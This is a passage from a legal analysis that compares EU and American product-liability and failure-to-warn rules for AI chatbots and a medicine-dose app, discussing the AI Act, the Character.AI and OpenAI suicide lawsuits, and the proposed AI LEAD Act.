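A court must also presume a defect if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements intended to protect against the kind of harm that occurred. Such requirements may come from the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI systems. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions that cover the system's limits and known risks. If such a provider leaves out a known danger and someone is injured as a result, the presumption should apply.

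These duties do not apply yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring. A second group of high-risk systems has until August 2028. This fits the timeline *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025), last updated in October 2026, which gives 2028 as the year the act takes full effect. Until the duties apply, a maker cannot breach them, so they cannot trigger the presumption. A court can still find that the public was entitled to expect equally good instructions, but the claimant has to make that case.

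The transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, as Mills notes. They require, for example, that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. These duties do little for the girl's family, because the father knew he was using an app, and an "AI" label is not meant to prevent arithmetic errors. They might help someone whose mental health suffered because they mistook a companion chatbot for a human, but the company would argue that Article 50 protects against deception and is not a product safety rule.

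Older rules may be more useful for the dose app. Software that calculates medicine doses is probably a medical device under Regulation 2017/745, which already requires makers to warn users of certain remaining risks. The delay to the AI Act does not affect those requirements.

### Late and uneven national laws

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to transpose the directive. The published text covered products placed on the market after that date and left earlier products under the 1985 directive, so neither directive covered products placed on the market on 9 December. Reed Smith reports that a corrigendum changed the new directive to cover products placed on the market after 8 December.

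By August, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished transposing the directive, according to Reed Smith. Twelve others had drafts, and seven, including France, Austria and Ireland, had taken first steps without publishing one. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's federal parliament, the Bundestag, was scheduled to vote on its law on 8 October, according to Hausding (2026) in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*. A coalition press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), confirmed that week that the law had passed. It applies from 9 December, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), an article for insurance brokers.

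National laws will differ despite Article 3, which generally forbids stricter or milder national rules. According to Reed Smith, the Finnish and Swedish proposals describe the "excessive difficulties" threshold in less demanding terms, which could make the presumption easier to obtain. The directive does not expressly allow this, so the matter may end up in court.

Finland's draft law, by contrast, would limit disclosure. The law firm Covington's blog Inside Privacy reported in June that the draft lets courts decide how a party presents existing evidence but not require it to create new material, and that it excludes fines and enforcement by bailiffs. The limit on new material is hard to reconcile with recital 42 of the directive. The lack of fines may matter less, since a company that refuses to disclose evidence still faces a presumption that its product is defective. Denmark's draft expressly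 allows orders for newly compiled documents, and the Belgian government has acknowledged that the directive goes beyond its existing rules on producing documents.

If the girl lives in a country that has not transposed the directive into national law, her family cannot sue the company on the basis of the directive alone. The Court of Justice settled this in *Faccini Dori* (1994). An Italian consumer had signed up for an English course at Milan's main station and wanted to cancel. An EU directive gave her that right, but Italy had not transposed it, and the Court held that she could not rely on it against a private company.

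The Court also described two ways around the problem. Once a directive's deadline has passed, national judges must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible. The old product liability statute normally remains in force until parliament replaces it, so a judge could read "movables" in that statute to include software. Judges who are free to weigh the evidence could also draw conclusions from a company's refusal to hand over its logs. But they cannot ignore clear words, such as an express 500-euro threshold for property damage.

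If interpretation fails, the family can seek compensation from the state for losses caused by its delay. In *Dillenkofer* (1996), the Court held that taking no measures by the deadline is in itself a serious enough breach to support such a claim. The family would still have to show that a timely law would have brought them compensation, so they would have to argue the whole product liability case against a government instead of the company. Suing the company in Germany would rarely help, because EU rules usually apply the law of the victim's home country if the product was sold there.

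The Commission can press governments that are late in passing the required laws. In September 2026 it sent letters of formal notice over several other directives and gave states two months to reply, as The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026) reported. Such proceedings may speed up legislation, but they do not compensate anyone.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

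In September 2022 the Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. This could have helped people suing a business that used an AI system carelessly, or people whose losses product liability does not cover, such as losses from discrimination. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

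The debate returned after AI agents caused harm during testing, before any commercial release. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat in the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal. Testing is a gap in the 2024 directive. Under Article 11(1)(a), a maker is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, and testing a product in a California laboratory would probably count as neither.

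*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by late October, the centrist groups allied with Commission President Ursula von der Leyen were divided over whether to bring AI liability rules back. One Green member argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". The comparison fits the 2024 directive better than the withdrawn proposal, which would still have required fault for liability.

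## American failure-to-warn claims over chatbots compared with the directive

The United States has no general federal statute on product liability. Each state has its own rules, mostly made by judges. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, summarises these rules in volumes called Restatements. A Restatement has no binding force in a state until that state's courts or legislature adopt it, and states have adopted different editions and different parts. Two people injured by the same chatbot in the same way may therefore get different results in different states.

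### Whether a warning can excuse a dangerous design

Most states started from § 402A of the Second Restatement, published in 1965, which makes sellers liable without fault for unreasonably dangerous defective products. Comment j to that section lets a seller who gives a warning assume that people will read and heed it, so a product with a warning is not defective if it is "safe for use if it is followed". Read literally, the comment would let a company avoid liability for a saw without a guard by printing "keep fingers away from the blade" on it.

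The Third Restatement of 1998 moved away from this. Under § 2(b), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and its omission leaves the product not reasonably safe. Section 2(c) applies the same test to missing or inadequate instructions and warnings. Under comment l, a maker that can reasonably design out a risk must do so rather than rely on a warning, because warnings are not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design". The article *Remove Child Before Washing* quotes both comments and describes the conflict between them as obvious.

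The Texas Supreme Court took the newer view in a case described in FindLaw's *New Warnings About Product Liability*. A man mounted a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim after seeing a prominent warning against it, with a picture of an exploding tyre throwing someone into the air. The tyre exploded and left him with permanent brain damage. His lawyer argued that other manufacturers already used a safer design, and the court upheld his compensation. California reached a similar position in *Hansen v. Sunnyside Products* (1997), which the legal research service Alexi quotes. Under *Hansen*, an adequate warning defeats a failure-to-warn claim but is only one factor in a design-defect claim.

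Comment l is close to recital 31 of the 2024 directive, but it also covers cases where no safer design is feasible, which the recital leaves open. Under the comment, adequate warnings will normally make the product reasonably safe in such cases. A language model's remaining errors may be one of them.

### Known risks and unread warnings

Under American no-fault liability for failure to warn, a maker only has to warn of risks that it knows of or could reasonably foresee, according to In Compliance Magazine, and the claimant usually has to prove that the risk met this standard. Under Article 11 of the directive, the maker has to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect. This difference hardly matters for a chatbot's well-known factual errors, but it could matter for emotional dependence on a companion app released in 2022, because the company might plausibly say that there was little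 scientific evidence of the risk at the time.

The claimant must also show that a proper warning would have prevented the injury. Nobody can observe how a user would have reacted to a warning that was never given, and in the chatbot cases the user is often dead. Courts in Texas, New Jersey and some other states therefore apply a heeding presumption, which assumes that the user would have followed a proper warning. They derived it from comment j, which lets sellers assume that people follow the warnings they get, and reasoned that users should have the benefit of the same assumption when a warning is missing. The maker can rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that this user ignored similar warnings.

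Other states reject the presumption. The Montana Supreme Court did so in *Riley v. American Honda* (1993), reasoning that warnings are everywhere and people often don't read or obey them. A Connecticut statute leaves the burden of proof with the claimant. California's courts have not adopted the presumption, which disadvantages the many families suing OpenAI there.

James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, the professors who drafted the Third Restatement, later decided that warning claims had become too easy to make. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, they proposed that a claimant should have to put forward a "reasonable alternative warning", just as a design claimant puts forward an alternative design. This would be useful in chatbot cases because a claimant could not simply allege that the company should have warned about dependence. The claimant would have to draft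 the message and specify when it should appear, such as at sign-up or after the fourth hour of a conversation.

Section 10 of the Third Restatement adds a duty to warn after the sale, which applies if four conditions are met:

1. The seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
2. The seller can identify the people who need the warning and can reasonably assume that they don't know of the risk.
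3. The seller can communicate the warning effectively, and those people can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

A toaster company usually fails the second condition because it doesn't know who owns its toasters. A chatbot company has user accounts and can message every user within a day, so it would usually meet the second and third conditions, and the burden under the fourth is small. However, not every state has adopted § 10, and the duty is only to warn. Under § 11, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if the government ordered a recall or the seller began one voluntarily and handled it carelessly. The directive puts more pressure on companies to repair the software, because they can lose the later-defect defence if it lacks a necessary safety update.

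### The Character.AI ruling

The most informative American ruling on these questions is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app for conversations with invented characters. He died by suicide in February 2024. Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. Her claims included no-fault product liability, negligence, failure to warn, deceptive trade practices and wrongful death. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case before any evidence was heard, so when she ruled in May 2025, she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true.

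The defendants argued that the app was a service, not a product. Florida follows § 402A, which does not define "product" and gives only tangible examples, such as a water heater and a chair. Conway noted that courts generally do not treat words and ideas as products, but that some distinguish an app from the ideas it conveys. In one Florida case, the court treated Lyft's app as a product after a person hit by a Lyft driver blamed the app for distracting the driver.

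Conway held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks, the characters' programmed human mannerisms and users' inability to exclude indecent content. She reasoned that conversations may ultimately have harmed Setzer, but that they were possible only because of the alleged defects. The EU Court of Justice similarly distinguished a newspaper from its advice in *Krone*, but Conway's distinction leaves more room for claimants because it recognises that a design defect can cause harm through a conversation.

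The defendants also relied on the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the model's output was speech. If higher courts disagree with her, American claimants will face a constitutional obstacle with no equivalent in the directive.

The defendants objected to the warning claim because Garcia had not alleged that she habitually monitored her son's technology or read software warnings. Under Florida law, a claimant who did not read the existing label, or who already knew the risk, cannot show that a missing warning caused the harm. But Conway knew of no authority requiring claimants to allege a history of heeding warnings. She found it enough that Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers. Conway dismissed only the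 claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether a warning would have changed anything.

### The suits against OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Their complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* includes design and failure-to-warn claims, and brings each under both strict liability and negligence. According to a law firm's summary, *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death and Product Liability Claims Over Teen's ChatGPT Use*, they allege that the company did not adequately warn teenagers and parents about psychological dependency and harmful outputs.

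In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed the boy's misuse of ChatGPT. It pointed to terms that barred minors from using the product without a parent's consent and told users not to rely on unchecked output. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

The terms are a weak defense to the warning claim. A notice that answers may be inaccurate doesn't warn parents about dependency, and parents who never opened the app had no reason to read its terms. The messages about seeking help are a stronger defense because they were specific and appeared during the conversations, but they don't fully answer the design claim. The parents allege that OpenAI had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family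 of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If blocking those conversations was a reasonable and safer design, comment l would require OpenAI to do it, even if the chatbot repeatedly recommended a helpline.

Many similar suits followed. In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate 12 wrongful death cases against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). By 1 December there were 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Newer complaints, such as *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026), also combine design and warning claims.

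No court appears to have decided on the merits whether a chatbot's warnings were adequate, in *Raine* or any other case. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, from 1 December 2026, still treats OpenAI's legal responsibility as an open question.

The attorneys general of eight states took a different route on 14 October 2026, suing OpenAI under consumer protection laws for allegedly misleading people about ChatGPT's safety and failing to disclose known risks adequately (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). The main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026), so the missing warnings are part of the alleged deception. Unlike the families, a state seeking penalties for deception generally does not have to prove that a particular user would have heeded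 a warning.

### A federal bill

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in the U.S. Senate in September 2025. It would create a federal product liability claim for harm from AI systems, which it expressly treats as products. Its warning test closely follows § 2(c) of the Third Restatement. The claimant would have to prove that the developer knew of the risk, or should have foreseen it, when the product left the developer's control. The bill does not define control, and a chatbot running on its developer's servers arguably never leaves that control.

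Under the bill, developers would not have to warn of open and obvious risks, but courts would presume that a risk was not obvious to a user under 18. The bill would also make terms of use unenforceable if they waive a claimant's rights, rule out a court or procedure, or unreasonably limit liability. Unlike the directive, it covers purely financial harm, so a user fined because of a chatbot's wrong tax advice could have a claim. It has no equivalent of comment l and would leave judges to decide whether a warning can make up for a poor design.

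*New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, an alert from the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, notes that the bill would apply to suits filed after enactment even if the harm came earlier, which could raise constitutional objections. The bill may never become law. The latest action listed in *AI LEAD Act*, a page on the bill tracker wtfvote.us, is its referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day the senators introduced it. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

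### The two systems side by side

| Issue | American state law | The 2024 directive | Which favours the claimant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software as a product | Disputed; some courts accept claims about an app's defects but not its ideas | Software is a product, but information is not | The directive |
| Warning instead of a safer design | Not enough under the Third Restatement; comment j of the Second is kinder to makers | Not enough for an otherwise defective product | The directive, slightly |
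| Knowledge of the risk | The claimant usually proves that the maker knew or could have known | The maker proves that nobody could have discovered the defect | The directive |
| Duties after release | In some states, a duty to warn under four conditions | No duty to update, but liability for defects that arise under the maker's control | The directive |
| Whether a warning would have been heeded | Presumed in some states, but not in California | Causation presumed if the damage is typical of the defect | The directive, except against states with a heeding presumption |
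| Access to evidence | Broad exchange of documents and sworn questioning before trial | Court-ordered disclosure once the claim is plausible | American law |
| Who decides, and damages | Often a jury, which may award punitive damages | Usually professional judges; the directive provides only for compensation | American law, in most cases |

American claimants have much better access to evidence. Once a claim survives a motion to dismiss, as Garcia's did, the claimant's lawyers can demand internal emails and question engineers under oath, whereas a European claimant gets only what a judge orders disclosed. Because of the presumptions in Article 10, however, a European family would have less to prove with the records it obtained.

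Legal fees affect who sues. American injury lawyers often work for a share of the compensation, and a losing claimant usually doesn't have to pay the other side's lawyers. In Germany and many other European countries, the loser pays. A family with a modest claim may therefore find it easier to get a lawyer in California, even if the law is more favorable in Europe. But an American company's terms of use may send the dispute to private arbitration, where there is no jury and the parties exchange much less evidence.

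### The wrong dose in California

Suppose the girl who received a triple dose lives in California. Her family would first have to show that the app is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate the wrong ones and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the book's ideas were not a product, much as the EU Court of Justice later held about the horseradish column. But the appeals court suggested that software might be a product if it fails to yield the result it was designed to give. A dose calculator that divides by the wrong number fits that description almost exactly.

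The family's best claim would be for a design defect. A safer design needs only a line of code that divides by the strength the father typed in, which would cost almost nothing. California courts would weigh the small grey notice as one factor, but it should not outweigh such a cheap fix. The family could also allege a manufacturing defect, which the Third Restatement, as reproduced in a course outline from NYU Law, defines as a departure from the product's intended design despite all possible care. The company presumably intended the app to use the number on the bottle. But every copy of the app may contain the same error, so a court might prefer to treat it as a design defect.

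The failure-to-warn claim is weaker. The father overlooked one notice, and the company would argue he would have overlooked a clearer one. Without a heeding presumption, the family would have to prove otherwise. In a state that still follows comment j, the company could even argue that the app was safe for anyone who asked a doctor, as the notice advised, though having to ask a doctor would defeat the app's purpose.

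If the arithmetic was right but the formula was unsafe for babies under six months, the warning claim would become the stronger one. California law, unlike the directive, would require the family to prove that the company knew or could have known of the danger.

The girl would probably win in both places on the division error, but she might receive different amounts. Under the directive, her father's carelessness does not reduce what the company owes her. In California, a defendant pays only its own share of non-economic losses, such as pain and suffering. If a jury valued the girl's pain at $100,000 and assigned 20% of the fault to her father, the company would owe $80,000 for her pain, plus the full hospital bill. But if internal emails showed that managers knew of the error and deliberately left it in place, the jury could add punitive damages worth far more than the $20,000 reduction.

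A real lawsuit presents a harder version of this example. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in California over her death, as Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reported. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. The parents can't point to a simple division error, and OpenAI can argue that the schedule was information or expression. They will have to identify a defect in the software that produced the schedule, or a warning that would have made their daughter call a doctor first.
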